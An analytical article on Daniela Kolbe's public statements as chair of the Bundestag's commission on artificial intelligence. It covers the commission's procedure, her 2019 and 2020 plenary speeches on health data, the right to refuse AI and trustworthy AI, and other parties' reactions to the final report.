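# Daniela Kolbe's public statements on artificial intelligence, 2018–2021

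## Daniela Kolbe and the Bundestag's commission on artificial intelligence

Daniela Kolbe is a physicist and a politician of Germany's Social Democratic Party (SPD). She represented Saxony in the Bundestag, the federal parliament, from 2009 to 2021 and served on its committee on labour and social affairs from 2014. From 2018 to 2020 she chaired the Bundestag's commission of inquiry on artificial intelligence (AI), whose 38 members studied what AI would change in Germany and what parliament should do about it. She made most of her public statements on AI while she was chair. A joint press statement on works councils, the elected bodies that represent employees within German firms, followed in May 2021.

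### What a commission of inquiry can and cannot do

In a commission of inquiry (*Enquete-Kommission*), members of the Bundestag and outside experts study a broad question together, write a report and recommend action. The Bundestag's English term, "study commission", is perhaps less confusing, because Germany also has parliamentary committees of inquiry, which are different bodies based on Article 44 of the constitution. A commission of inquiry has no such article. It is based on parliament's general right to draw up its own rules of procedure, according to the Bundestag's official explainer, *Tasks of study commissions*.

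Under Rule 56 of its rules of procedure, the Bundestag may set up a commission to prepare decisions on extensive and important matters, and must do so if a quarter of its members ask. Much of the detail comes from later rulings by the committee that interprets the rules. The Bundestag's *GO-BT* includes eleven of these rulings alongside the text of Rule 56. A ruling of November 1999 gives experts and members of parliament the same standing in a commission. At an ordinary hearing, experts supply information but take no part in the later deliberations.

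However, the party groups suggest the experts, as Carstensen notes in *Study Commissions in German Parliaments*. The Bundestag's staffing list for the AI commission, *Besetzung der Projektgruppen der Enquete-Kommission Künstliche Intelligenz* (2020), shows every expert in a party group's row, next to that group's members of parliament.

Under a ruling of March 2000, the Bundestag cannot refer a bill to a study commission for deliberation. At most, a commission can send the responsible committee an expert opinion on a bill, which has the same weight as any other expert's advice and which the committee need not adopt. According to the Bundestag's *Study commissions*, a commission's recommendations can be put to a vote only after the plenary or the federal government introduces them as a motion or a bill. They are called simply *Empfehlungen* (recommendations), whereas a permanent committee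 issues *Beschlussempfehlungen* (recommendations for a resolution). Kolbe asked the Bundestag to act on the commission's findings, but she had no procedural means of making it do so.

Members who disagree with the majority may write a dissenting opinion (*Sondervotum*), which the commission must include in its report. Even advisory members without a vote have this right. Schröder and Röspel (2020), both members of the AI commission, counted 71 dissenting opinions and six replies to them in its final report.

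### Mandate and members

In May 2018 the leaders of the governing coalition's two parliamentary groups, the SPD and the Union (the Christian Democratic CDU and its Bavarian sister party, the CSU), agreed to propose a commission on AI. In announcing the plan, the CSU-Landesgruppe (2018) emphasized competition, writing that AI was becoming a decisive factor for German firms and that Germany should take the lead in innovation.

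The commission's full title is "Artificial Intelligence – Social Responsibility and Economic, Social and Ecological Potential". According to the official English summary of its final report (Bundestag, 2020), the members were first to reach a common understanding of the technology, then to investigate its present and future effects on different areas of society, and finally to jointly develop recommendations for lawmakers.

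The party groups of the Union, the SPD, the liberal FDP and the socialist Die Linke set up the commission. The English summary dates the decision to 26 June 2018, but 28 June is almost certainly correct. In the SPD-Bundestagsfraktion's *Künstliche Intelligenz ist was wir daraus machen* (2018), a press release from the SPD's parliamentary group dated 28 June, deputy group leader Sören Bartol announced that the Bundestag had taken the decision "today". The same four groups also proposed a sister commission on vocational training. Their motion for it, the Bundestag's *Einsetzung einer Enquete-Kommission „Berufliche Bildung in der digitalen Arbeitswelt“* (2018), is dated 26 June, but the minutes of that commission's first meeting, the Bundestag's *Kurzprotokoll der 1. Sitzung* (2018), place the decision in the sitting of 28 June. The English summary probably gives the date of the motion instead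 of the date of the vote.

The far-right AfD and the Greens were not among the four groups, but both took seats. The commission first met on 27 September 2018, with the Bundestag's president, Wolfgang Schäuble, attending. It had 19 members of parliament and 19 experts, although Rule 56 recommends no more than nine members besides those the party groups send from their own ranks.

The SPD presented its four experts in the SPD-Bundestagsfraktion's *SPD stellt Sachverständige für Enquete Kommission "Künstliche Intelligenz" vor* (2018). They were the roboticist Sami Haddadin, Lothar Schröder from the executive of the trade union ver.di, Lena-Sophie Müller of the digital-society network D21 and the lawyer Jan Kuhlen.

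Other bodies in Berlin were advising on AI at the same time. In a panel discussion printed in the magazine of FIfF, a German association of computing professionals, one speaker distinguished them by who wanted their advice. The commission worked only for the Bundestag, while the Digital Council, attached to the chancellor, and the Data Ethics Commission belonged to the government.

### Project groups and timetable

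The commission did its detailed work in six project groups, each covering a different field. Every party group in the Bundestag chaired one.

| Project group | Chair | Working phase |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Business | Ronja Kemmer (Union) | first |
| 2. Government | Anke Domscheit-Berg (Die Linke) | first |
| 3. Health | Anna Christmann (Greens) | first |
| 4. Work, education and research | René Röspel (SPD) | second |
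| 5. Mobility | Daniela Kluckert (FDP) | second |
| 6. Media | Joana Cotar (AfD) | second |

Kolbe was a full member of the commission's health group and a deputy member of its group on work, education and research. This is a little surprising, since labour policy was her committee field and the subject of her 2021 statement. The SPD's full members in the work group were Röspel, Haddadin and Schröder.

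The first three groups finished their drafts in 2019. The Bundestag's agenda for the commission's 14th meeting, *Tagesordnung 14. Sitzung*, scheduled a vote on amendments to those drafts and progress reports from the other three groups. The commission published summaries at the end of each phase. The business group's summary, the Bundestag's *Projektgruppe „KI und Wirtschaft“ Zusammenfassung der vorläufigen Ergebnisse* (2019), is dated 18 December 2019. The plenary held an interim debate that same month. The summary on work, the Bundestag's *Projektgruppe „KI und Arbeit, Bildung, Forschung“ Zusammenfassung der vorläufigen Ergebnisse* (2020), is dated 7 September 2020.

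Alongside the group reports, the commission wrote a general part on matters common to all the fields, such as data, law and ethics. The Bundestag's *Tagesordnung 15. Sitzung* (2019) lists the structure of this part and a draft definition of AI as agenda items for late November 2019. The members ultimately chose to leave AI undefined, but they described what the term covers and concentrated on systems that learn from data. In the passages that Schröder and Röspel excerpted, the commission confined itself to systems already in use or realistic within a few years, and noted that experts thought it very unlikely that machines would come near human abilities in the short or medium term. So "AI" in Kolbe's statements from these years refers to systems such as diagnostic software, driver assistance and recommendation systems.

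The pandemic forced the commission to hold its later meetings online or in hybrid form and to cancel a planned trip to Russia and Finland. The commission presented its findings to the public on 28 September 2020. The final report was about 800 pages long and resulted from 94 meetings of the commission and its project groups. It appeared on 28 October as Bundestag paper 19/23700, and the plenary debated it on 5 November.

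### The chair and the party's spokesman

A chair works for the commission as a whole. Under a ruling of December 2000, she must carry out its decisions, including publishing its opinions in the form the members voted for, even if she believes they break the rules. She must raise such doubts before the vote. Kolbe's deputy, Stefan Sauer, came from the Union.

Much of the preparation happened in meetings of the *Obleute*, the members who lead for each party group. They prepare the commission's sittings and advise the chair. Their agreements bind nobody until the full commission has voted for them, and before the vote each of the *Obleute* has to explain them to the members and experts on his or her own side. Kolbe then reported on these meetings to the full commission. These reports are listed on the agenda of the 14th meeting and in the Bundestag's *Tagesordnung 18. Sitzung*, both of which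 she signed.

René Röspel was the SPD's *Obmann*, responsible for stating the party's position. The SPD-Bundestagsfraktion's press release on the day of the first meeting, *Bundestag setzt Enquete-Kommission Künstliche Intelligenz ein* (2018), gave his view, although the commission's chair was also a Social Democrat. He spoke for the party again two years later in the SPD-Bundestagsfraktion's *Künstliche Intelligenz ist die nächste Stufe der Digitalisierung* (2020), on the day the final report came out. He and Schröder also compiled a selection from the report for trade unionists. In it, Schröder assessed 21 of ver.di's demands on AI and judged that the commission had met 15, partly met four and not met two.

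Readers can easily mistake Röspel's words for Kolbe's because the two belonged to the same party and worked on the same subject. In Andreas Wille's interview *»Big Data«, gleich Kontrolle und Profit?* (2019), for example, the introduction names Kolbe as chair, but Röspel gives all the answers. He said that AI must serve people and not the other way round, that employees must have a part in introducing it at their workplaces, and that Europe must not accept AI as a formula for control and profit. Kolbe later spoke on similar themes, but his answers are not evidence of her views in 2019.

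The division of labour was less strict in the plenary. According to the Bundestag's record of 5 November 2020, Schäuble called Kolbe to speak as a member of the SPD, but she spoke largely as the former head of a cross-party body. She thanked Sauer, who represented another party, as "my deputy" and Röspel, her own party's spokesman, as "my *Obmann*". A sentence from that speech may therefore give the commission's agreed position, the SPD's, or her own, and readers need to check it against the final report to see which.

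### Human-centred AI

The commission agreed most clearly on human-centred AI, which it took as its guiding model. According to the Bundestag's English summary, the first purpose of AI applications should be "human well-being and dignity", and they should benefit society as a whole. They should also preserve, and possibly strengthen, people's control over their own lives and their freedom to decide.

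The commission gave an economic reason for this as well as a moral one. It expected people to trust AI that respects these aims, and it regarded that trust as the key to public acceptance and commercial success. It saw commercial success as the way to establish "AI made in Europe" and so prevent AI built on other values from shaping European society. The model states a purpose but includes no test for whether an application is human-centred. This vagueness probably made it easier for six parties to agree on.

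The commission's members agreed on the model. The summary attributes it to the commission as a whole, and no dissenting opinion is noted against that passage, whereas a footnote in the chapter on data names 14 dissenters from the Union's side, including Kolbe's deputy. Peter Felser of the AfD told the Bundestag that his party had voted for the final report, and he listed a value-based, human-centred European AI among the things that "we" demand in it. He argued that such an AI would need European hardware, software and networks.

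Nadine Schön of the Union called the report a good basis, but wanted German policy to move from collecting as little data as possible to handling data with care. Mario Brandenburg said the FDP supported the report, but he would have liked more optimism and complained about attempts to load social problems onto a technology.

Opening the same debate, Kolbe said she wanted AI that puts people at the centre to prevail. By then, parties from Die Linke to the AfD agreed on this, so the phrase did not set her apart from any other speaker, and her own priorities have to be found in her more specific requests.

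### Which of her statements survive

Three of Kolbe's statements on AI survive in full. Two are plenary speeches, one from the interim debate of December 2019 and one from the debate on the final report in November 2020. The Bundestag's stenographers recorded both, including the applause and interruptions. The third is a press release of May 2021 on the works council law. Because she issued it jointly with others, its wording is weaker evidence of her personal emphasis than a speech is.

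Her other appearances are recorded only second-hand, in reports or photographs. The least informative record is of 28 September 2020, when she opened the public presentation of the commission's findings in Berlin. The Bundestag's programme for the afternoon allots the first 15 minutes to her and the moderator, Nadine Kreutzer. A photograph in the archive of the Bundestag (2020), taken at 13:07, shows her during the opening. The event was livestreamed, but neither the programme nor the caption includes a quotation from her. She also signed the commission's agendas, which list items of business and contain none of her opinions.

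## Her statements while the commission was working, 2018 to September 2020

Kolbe's speech in the interim debate of 20 December 2019 is the earliest of her three surviving statements on AI. Searches of the Bundestag's website, the parliamentary newspaper *Das Parlament* and the SPD's *vorwärts* found no interview with her on the subject, though broadcasters and regional papers may have one in their archives.

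The day before the debate, the commission published short summaries of the provisional results of its groups on business, government and health. Röspel commented on them for the party in the SPD-Bundestagsfraktion's *Der Mehrwert von KI muss sozial sein* (2019). The plenary then discussed the first half of the commission's work for an hour. The verbatim record, the Bundestag's *Stenografischer Bericht, 138. Sitzung* (2019), lists 15 speakers. Röspel spoke first and said the order surprised him a little, perhaps because he had expected the chair to open. Kolbe spoke seventh, after one member from each of the six party groups, so she could answer them.

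She spent much of the speech thanking the members of parliament and the experts. She said the members had taken on the commission's work on top of their normal load, and that her own learning curve had been very steep. The experts had spent the year travelling across the country and getting used to politics, and she was surprised that this had not put them off. In the rest of the speech, she argued for the commission's way of working, made some remarks on health and care, and replied twice to opposition members.

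### Concrete questions and broad agreement

This was Kolbe's second commission of inquiry, and she thought it unusually concrete. Its members were examining particular fields in depth as well as holding what she called the "meta-debate". She believed this made black-and-white thinking harder, because concrete problems need concrete answers. She also sought agreement because she thought a broader consensus would make it easier for the next Bundestag, or perhaps even the current one, to carry out what the commission decided.

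The business group's experience partly supports what she said. According to the Bundestag's summary of the group's results, its members began with very different views. Some associated AI with productivity and a better life, while others feared that it would worsen existing problems of social justice and employment. They also disagreed about whether an AI system is value-neutral, an "empty shell". Both sides could cite studies, and no generally accepted data existed to settle the matter. The group therefore began by establishing the facts, agreed on a common goal for 2030 and worked through scenarios for start-ups, mid-sized firms and large corporations.

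Some of the proposals are quite specific. The group wanted a standard national contract to settle rights and patents when universities and firms work together. It also wanted test sites under lighter regulation, such as a particular hospital or a motorway, where researchers could try out systems in real conditions. The summary gives no costs or deadlines for these proposals.

The members of the group on government disagreed over concrete questions. Anke Domscheit-Berg of Die Linke, who had chaired the group, told the Bundestag that her party would write a dissenting opinion on internal security and the military. She wanted to sort AI systems into risk classes and to ban those in the highest class if necessary. She considered facial recognition in public places and autonomous weapons unacceptable. Stefan Sauer of the Union, Kolbe's deputy, agreed that the group's biggest conflict had been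 over security, above all with Die Linke. He was glad that the group had looked soberly at the facial recognition trial at Berlin's Südkreuz station. He said the members agreed on an international ban on lethal autonomous weapons, although they had not all wanted the same wording.

Kolbe's argument seems to work better for some questions than for others. People who disagree about AI in general may well agree on how to test it in a hospital, but going into detail about whether the police should use it at all can make the disagreement clearer. Outsiders also couldn't tell in December 2019 how broad the consensus was, because the business summary gave the majority's position and left dissenting opinions for the final report.

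### Health data and the right to say no

Kolbe's only comment on what AI was already doing was that "this technology is here". She said that everyone in the commission wanted to use it and that failing to act was not an option. AI was available by then, but few German firms had adopted it. The business group found that it had not yet spread across the economy, and according to the Bundestag's later summary on work, 6 percent of firms were using or introducing AI in 2020.

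Her main example was health, her own group's field. She saw huge opportunities in diagnosis and therapy and welcomed the group's proposals on releasing data. She said many people would have to volunteer their data for research, with protection, so that good AI products could come "from Germany too".

The Greens restated the group's recommendation in a question to the federal government, and the government's reply, *Umsetzung der Handlungsempfehlungen aus der ersten Halbzeit der Enquete-Kommission Künstliche Intelligenz* (2020), reprints it. The group wanted patients to be able to release their data in graduated steps and withdraw their consent later. It also wanted close coordination with the data protection authorities, and trusted bodies to manage the health registers. Kolbe's summary was accurate but left out the right to withdraw consent.

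Joana Cotar of the AfD also wanted more health data for research, but she blamed the shortage on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). She said that researchers in China and the United States could usually get all the data they needed, whereas the GDPR made life "a bit" difficult for researchers in Europe. She called for good data protection but also for a revision of the GDPR, and wanted the Bundestag to take up the idea of data donation.

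The majority of the business group took a milder line. It listed obstacles to collecting and processing personal data among Europe's problems, but recommended waiting for the European Commission's review of the GDPR before deciding whether it needed reform. In a footnote, the SPD and the Greens rejected the view that protecting personal data is an obstacle. Kolbe did not mention the GDPR. Her proposal relied on persuading people to share data under their own control. Cotar likewise wanted campaigns to reduce people's fear of sharing data, but the two differed on whether the law also had to change.

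Kolbe's sharpest exchange was with Mario Brandenburg of the FDP. In his speech, he objected to a sentence in one of the group reports saying that there must be a right to decide against AI applications. He said the sentence might be correct but subtly stirred up fear, and that the report contained no matching right to use AI. He asked who would help a person who wanted to use AI to defend against a prejudiced human judgment. The stenographers noted that Kolbe called out during the speech, but they did not record her words.

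Kolbe replied from the lectern that AI offered great opportunities in care for the elderly and the sick, and that the commission therefore had to talk about acceptance. She said people would accept AI in care only if those receiving it could say "No, not for me, please." Brandenburg called back that positive cases were needed too.

Kolbe and Brandenburg disagreed less than their exchange suggests. Brandenburg had also said that nobody should force progress on people who do not want it, and he objected only to the emphasis. Kolbe was defending her own group's recommendation that patients be able to decide against the use of AI. She argued that a right to refuse makes people readier to accept the technology. She did not answer his question about the person who would rather have a machine's judgment than a human's. Neither discussed what refusing would mean when software works in the background,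 for example in planning a nursing home's shifts.

This right to refuse was the only rule for AI that Kolbe proposed in the speech. She said nothing about risk classes or bans, even though Domscheit-Berg had just called for both.

### The European path

Several other speakers placed Germany and Europe between China and the United States, Röspel most plainly. He said that in China the state uses AI to monitor its citizens, while in the United States everything is very unregulated. He believed that the Bundestag agreed on a European and German model in which AI serves people, does not monitor them and brings sensible progress for society.

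Members of other parties shared the aim of a European path but meant different things by it. Ronja Kemmer of the Union, who had chaired the business group, called on the Bundestag to "dare more AI". Dieter Janecek of the Greens asked whether she meant Chinese AI, which he equated with a total surveillance state, or Swedish AI, which he called social and ecological. Kemmer called back, "European!" She argued that Europe could lead only with a technical and scientific advantage, robust infrastructure and business models that can grow. She also warned that Germany would fall behind if it treated every possible error of an AI system as a reason to slow down.

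Janecek wanted a European model that was social, ecological and sustainable and that protected civil liberties. He complicated Röspel's contrast by treating surveillance as a danger from American companies as well as from the Chinese state. He saw a path to the total surveillance state in Amazon's voice assistant Alexa and in the monitoring of workers at Amazon's sites.

Peter Felser of the AfD also rejected "Chinese or American conditions", but he worried mainly about dependence on foreign technology. He said the world's ten largest hardware manufacturers included no European company, and the ten largest software makers only one, SAP. He asked how the government meant to keep control of citizens' data if Germany's future mobile networks were probably going to be Chinese.

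The business group tried to combine these concerns by calling for an independent European path in the data economy, with high-quality AI services and carefully designed regulation. But it saw little prospect for a pioneer in ethics that lacked technical ability, infrastructure and business models. It identified three main weaknesses: promising pilots were slow to grow into large projects, digital infrastructure was late to reach the whole country, and Europe lacked technological sovereignty in areas such as computing power and cloud services. The economics ministry had started a European cloud project, GAIA-X, but the group did not yet feel able to judge it.

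Money was another problem. Germany planned to spend 3 billion euros on AI by 2025, more than France or Britain, but according to the summary, one Chinese city, "Tijan" (probably Tianjin), planned to spend 12.8 billion. Cotar, a member of the group, cited the same figure in the debate, and the stenographers' record also spells the city "Tijan".

Kolbe did not join this discussion. The closest she came was her remark about AI products from Germany, which concerns industry more than values.

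### Published summaries and closed meetings

Domscheit-Berg had expected a commission open to the public, and she was disappointed. She told the Bundestag that the project groups met in private, and that the full commission let the public listen to experts' short talks but switched off the livestream and sent guests out before members asked questions. The majority had rejected her party's motions to publish the three group reports in full, so only the first chapter of each had appeared. The public would be able to comment in spring 2020, which she thought too late to make much difference.

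Kolbe called this criticism "remarkable". She said the commission had originally decided to publish nothing at this stage and had since gone considerably further. She invited Domscheit-Berg to find out more on the commission's website. Röspel and Sören Bartol, both of the SPD, had already interjected that the reports were unfinished.

This answers only part of the complaint. Publishing summaries was better than publishing nothing, and there is a reasonable case for withholding drafts that members are still amending. But Kolbe did not address the closed question sessions or the timing of public participation. An agenda she signed supports Domscheit-Berg's description of the meetings. For the commission's 18th meeting, the Bundestag announced about two hours of public talks by five speakers, including the computer scientist Katharina Zweig and Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch. Questions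 and discussion followed in a closed session.

Near the end of her speech, Kolbe said her Christmas wish was for a little more non-partisan spirit in the coming year. She said the experts were already setting a good example, because the commission was working towards a parliamentary consensus and not party resolutions. Only SPD members had applauded her call for action and her reply to Brandenburg, but the whole house applauded when she closed by thanking the commission's secretariat.

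### The government's answer

Kolbe had said that not acting was no option. Achim Berg, president of Bitkom, the association of Germany's digital industry, was more impatient. In a statement on the day of the debate, he said he wanted implementation to begin the next day, starting with proposals such as those on health, without waiting for the commission to write everything down (Bitkom, 2019).

The Greens asked the government what it had done with the commission's first results, in a question that the Bundestag (2020) published on 26 March 2020. Anna Christmann, who had chaired the health group, was the first signatory. The Greens argued that the government should take up recommendations while the commission was still working. They pointed to an earlier commission, on the internet and digital society, whose recommendations no government had ever taken up, as far as they knew.

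They went through the summaries almost item by item. They asked whether the government would check the AI systems used by public authorities according to their risk class, whether it would adapt approval procedures in health care to new technologies, and how it would enable patients to refuse AI. For most of the proposals, they also asked who was responsible and how much money was available.

The German government gave a single reply to all 25 questions about the summaries. It said it was following the commission's work closely but did not act on provisional reports or assess them in public, because this would pre-empt the final report, the Bundestag's debate on it and the government's revision of its November 2018 AI strategy. It said the revision would draw on all available reports and recommendations from relevant bodies.

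The Greens received no answer on any individual recommendation, though this was not a rejection, and ministries may have used the summaries internally. The procedural argument is fair, since the commission itself had labelled the results provisional. Kolbe had hoped that the sitting Bundestag might carry out some of the recommendations, but that now depended on a final report due after the summer break, when only about a year of the parliamentary term would remain.

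### September 2020

In December 2019 Kolbe mentioned work, mobility and media only as fields still in progress, but Röspel had already predicted that AI would create more jobs than it destroyed and asked what it meant for co-determination. When the commission published the three remaining summaries on 25 September 2020, Röspel again spoke for the party, in the SPD-Bundestagsfraktion's *Arbeit mit KI und trotz KI* (2020).

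Three days later Kolbe opened the public presentation, whose title translates as "Shaping the future together now with artificial intelligence". Her opening words are missing, but according to the Bundestag's programme, expert panels followed her, first on society, government and media, then on health and mobility, and finally on business and work, under the title "AI as saviour and bogeyman". The party groups then gave their conclusions, beginning with the Union, the FDP and Die Linke.

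## Her speech on the final report, 5 November 2020

Kolbe handed the final report to the Bundestag's president, Wolfgang Schäuble, shortly after noon on 28 October 2020. Members of all six party groups joined them for a photograph, now in the Bundestag's archive. A second photograph shows the handover (Bundestag, 2020). Neither caption quotes her, and the only record of her view of the finished report is from the plenary debate a week later.

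The Bundestag had set aside an hour to debate the report. Kolbe spoke first, evidently pleased that parliament had given the subject its "prime time", nine o'clock on a Thursday morning. She spent most of her speech urging her colleagues to pick up the report. Fourteen speakers followed. According to the Bundestag's record, nobody had tabled a motion, because the party groups had already voted inside the commission. At the end, Schäuble simply declared that the house had taken note of the report.

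### Appeals to the specialist committees

Kolbe thought the debate came at the right moment. She said AI systems already strongly affected some areas of life and some industries, and she expected them to influence every area of life. She and the other members had come to see this over their two years of work. She did not say when this would happen or how strong the influence would be. Röspel had been a little bolder in the SPD-Bundestagsfraktion's press release on the day of the handover, saying that AI would leave hardly any area untouched in the near future.

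In a passage of its report that Schröder and Röspel reprinted, the commission cited an economics ministry study in which 75 percent of the German firms surveyed considered AI irrelevant to them. This figure does not refute Kolbe, who was making a forecast, but it helps to explain why she pressed her colleagues so hard.

She then returned to a point from the interim debate. People can and must make some general statements about AI, she said, but the subject becomes really exciting when they look at its concrete effects and what they can do about them. So she went through the Bundestag's specialist committees and told each what it would find in the 800-page report.

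This was probably a good tactic. A health politician is more likely to read a chapter on hospitals than a general text on AI, and the committees do the detailed work on bills. But some questions affect every field, especially how to regulate AI and how freely researchers and companies may use personal data. Kolbe mentioned regulation only as a keyword, alongside antitrust law, for the members who deal with Europe, and she did not mention data protection.

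Kolbe did not have time to explain the commission's positions on antitrust and regulation in full. On antitrust, its business group wanted clear rules of conduct for dominant platforms, more practical control for firms over their own data, and legal certainty for companies that pool data. On regulation, the commission warned against treating all AI as suspect and wanted to limit requirements to high-risk applications.

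Kolbe told the members responsible for the economy that the report was compulsory reading and that they would have to "get going" much harder if Germany really wanted its own AI. The business group had discussed support for start-ups and shared pools of data. According to the Bundestag summary, a minority in the group thought that only AI that serves the common good deserved support. Kolbe did not discuss that disagreement. She also asked for more effort in research and education, and recommended the report to the members dealing with transport, culture and the budget.

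### Two claims about the report

Kolbe told the health politicians that the commission had described the opportunities in their field in an "extremely consensual" way. Other members' remarks in the debate support this description. Mario Brandenburg of the FDP called the health group's work "a really great report", Anna Christmann of the Greens praised its detailed account of the data pools that medical AI needs, and nobody attacked it. The health group's summary, which the Bundestag published in December 2019, is weaker evidence because it gives only the majority's position, as the business group's summary does.

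The proposals in that summary are also as concrete as she said. Besides a national register for the data that patients release, the group wanted the federal government and the states to harmonise their data protection rules quickly. It also recommended raising the rate of investment in health IT to the international level of 4 percent, and cited an estimate by the association of university hospitals that each hospital was 5 to 10 million euros short every year. It wanted the government to produce a strategy within a year and fund its steps over the following five years.

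The members agreed that medicine should use AI, and on many of the practical steps, but they still disagreed about data law. Elvan Korkmaz-Emre of the SPD told the Bundestag she was astonished by dissenting opinions that would strike out two principles of the GDPR. Under these principles, organisations may use personal data only for the purposes they collected it for, and may collect no more than they need. The same rules apply to research on patients' data.

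Kolbe also told the health politicians that the report had ideas for handling pandemics with AI. These are in the general part, not in the health group's chapter, which the group developed before the coronavirus arrived. Christmann said her party had pushed for separate treatment of the pandemic and of climate protection. She gave the example of software that recognises Covid-19 from the sound of a cough.

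Kolbe also spoke about work. She thought this was where most people were really worried about AI, and that they wanted to know what it would do to their own jobs. She said the report made "very concrete" proposals, especially on labour-market research and co-determination, which she took up again in 2021.

The research proposals are specific about what to study, but "very concrete" overstates their detail. According to the work group's Bundestag summary, its members wanted funding programmes to record and analyse AI's effects on the labour market, and wanted researchers, industry associations and trade unions to monitor individual sectors together. They also recommended long-term funding for research inside firms, including social and behavioural research, on how AI affects employees, their work and the skills they need. The summary gives no sums or dates for these proposals.

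Such research was needed because the group had found few solid results on AI and employment. In earlier waves of automation, new jobs had more than made up for the lost ones, but AI might affect mental work that earlier automation had not, and the group could not say whether new jobs would make up for the losses again. Röspel added in the debate that counting jobs was not enough. If robots replace ten forklift drivers while twenty jobs appear elsewhere, he said, Social Democrats still have to ask what happens to the ten. Research inside firms could help answer that question in a way that national employment figures could not.

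### Trustworthy AI as a selling point

Between the appeals and the thanks, Kolbe made an economic argument. She said that for human-centred AI to prevail, Germany needed systems that people can trust and that do something useful and meaningful well, perhaps solving real problems. She added that such systems could also be a "unique selling point" and a real economic opportunity.

A unique selling point is a feature that buyers want and competing products lack. Kolbe's argument therefore assumes that buyers can tell a trustworthy system from an untrustworthy one, that they will choose it even when a rival is cheaper or more powerful, and that competitors will not offer the same thing. She gave no evidence for these assumptions and named no product, customer or market in which trust had decided a sale.

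The commission had at least seen that trustworthy AI was hard to recognise, and buyers evidently had no reliable label to go by in 2020. The commission's business group thought that a quality seal developed by a German AI association in 2019 could create trust if it had broader support and more concrete criteria. The group also suggested an international classification of AI products, similar to the energy labels on household appliances.

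It is harder to judge whether they would choose trustworthy AI. Nadine Schön of the Union cited a survey in which two out of three people in Germany wanted to use the opportunities of AI, compared with about half two years earlier. But people can welcome AI without paying extra for a careful version of it. Peter Felser of the AfD, who was arguing for European independence, opened his speech by listing what Germans used: American notebooks, Google, Amazon and American social media, with Chinese networks carrying the data. His list suggests that people often choose digital products for reasons that have little to do with where they come from or whose values went into them.

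Competitors are probably the biggest problem for the argument. If European customers insist on the safeguards, a foreign company can adopt them too, and the feature would no longer be unique. The commission also described how companies with large stores of data gain an advantage in AI that rivals with little data can hardly challenge. Petra Sitte of Die Linke concluded that individual applications "made in Germany" could not compete with this concentration of power. The business group's warning about a pioneer in ethics applies here too, and Kolbe's condition that the systems must work well addresses only part of it.

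Danyal Bayaz of the Greens made the point more constructively than Sitte. He wanted Germany to become a champion in AI ethics, and said it would also have to become one in using AI. Kolbe would probably have agreed, since she had just told the economic politicians to speed up. Her argument seems most plausible for products such as medical software, where buyers have to worry about safety anyway, and much less plausible for free consumer services.

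Schön also wanted AI "made in Europe" to become Europe's distinguishing feature, so the two governing parties shared the idea. Sitte objected to the reasoning itself, saying that the majority had followed a *Standortlogik*, a concern with Germany's attractiveness as a place to do business, and that she had repeatedly had to press for the common good. Kolbe's argument depends on the two aims being compatible, and she did not say which should come first when they conflict.

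### What the other parties thought of the report

Near the end of her speech, Kolbe said, "This report has turned out well." Felser called it the lowest common denominator of all the party groups. His party had added several opinions of its own, and he regarded the report as a first step on a long road. Kolbe also said that the work was only beginning, but she valued the agreement that he found thin. Both had a point. A text that both the Greens and the AfD can support has probably lost some of its sharper proposals, and readers have to look for those in the 71 dissenting opinions, none of which Kolbe mentioned.

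Daniela Kluckert of the FDP, who had chaired the group on mobility, replied to Felser's criticism. She said that the AfD had not written a line or taken part in a discussion in the group. Marc Jongen of the AfD called out, "Unbelievable!"

Brandenburg said that the FDP had used dissenting opinions sparingly, for matters of principle such as regulating a technology before it is in wide use. He argued that AI had not yet spread far enough in Germany for people to judge it from experience. He added that Germany was behind in many areas, and compared it to a runner in last place who demands a speed limit for everyone else. Kolbe did not respond to this in her speech, although it bears directly on her selling point. Strict rules might slow German developers down so much that they have no trustworthy product to sell, but without any rules buyers have less reason to trust the product.

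The coalition was divided on how to regulate AI. Schön opposed dividing systems into many narrow risk classes and wanted rules that depend on the context of use. Korkmaz-Emre presented the SPD's dissenting opinion, which called for several levels of regulation based on the risk to individuals and society. She said that Instagram filters and autonomous weapons obviously needed different treatment. The two positions may have been closer than they looked, because a system's risk depends largely on its use. The members had agreed to recommend tying transparency requirements to how critical a system is in the particular case, which either party could interpret as supporting its own view. Kolbe's preference for concrete cases is close to Schön's reasoning, but she drew no conclusion from it about regulation.

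Criticism of how the commission involved the public had grown since December 2019, when Kolbe rejected Anke Domscheit-Berg's complaint about it. Sitte said the majority had put off involving the public for at least a year and a half, until results were available, and that this must never happen again in a commission of inquiry. Christmann agreed that the online consultation had come "much too late". Brandenburg, who applauded Sitte on this point, also wanted more participation and thought the members had written the report for parliament and neglected everyone else. He said they had discussed high technology for two years and produced 800 pages of paper.

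Kolbe did not address this criticism. She advised members of the Bundestag to read the report, which is consistent with Brandenburg's description. Her deputy, Stefan Sauer of the Union, answered that the report was also for the general public, that it had summaries throughout, and that the commission's members had written only about 500 of the pages themselves.

Die Linke was the only party group to abstain in the commission, and Kolbe did not mention this in her speech. She spoke before all the members who criticised the abstention and had no second turn, but she could have raised it herself, because the dissenting opinions had been in print for a week. She probably kept quiet because she was presenting a joint report. Sauer, Kluckert and two other Union speakers reproached Die Linke for abstaining. Sitte gave several reasons for the abstention, including weapons. The commission had asked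 for the *Ächtung* of autonomous weapons, a term from international negotiations that roughly means outlawing them. Sitte found this far too vague and wanted the government to demand an immediate ban. When Korkmaz-Emre later thanked Kolbe for leading the commission, every party group except the AfD applauded.

### Reactions outside parliament

On the day of the handover, Achim Berg welcomed the report in a statement from Bitkom (2020), calling it a "mammoth work" and a lasting work of reference. He wanted Germany to give up the principle of collecting as little data as possible, and he thought calls for a separate AI law went in completely the wrong direction. For high-risk uses, he preferred to build on each sector's existing rules. Bitkom was not independent of the commission, because Susanne Dehmel, a member of its management, had been one of the commission's experts.

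Hoffmann (2020) was much more critical in *Nicht besonders clever*, an article on AI and journalism for the weekly *Jungle World*. She wrote that none of the project groups had developed concrete measures. The media group, for example, had suggested a possible digital tax without explaining what it would look like. She also noted that the members could not agree on the SPD's proposal for an "Algorithmen-TÜV", an inspection body for algorithms named after the organisations that test German cars. The body was meant to protect people from discrimination by software, for instance when they apply for a loan or a job.

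Hoffmann's judgement is the opposite of Kolbe's and goes too far, because the health group's register is a concrete measure. But she is right that the digital tax lacks detail, and the same problem weakens the proposals on labour-market research.

### How quickly the government acted

Kolbe ended by asking the Bundestag to carry out the report's recommendations "together, and quickly". She set no deadline and did not say which of them, more than 230 by Brandenburg's count, should come first. Kluckert was more specific and wanted every ministry to choose ten AI applications, put them out to tender and introduce them.

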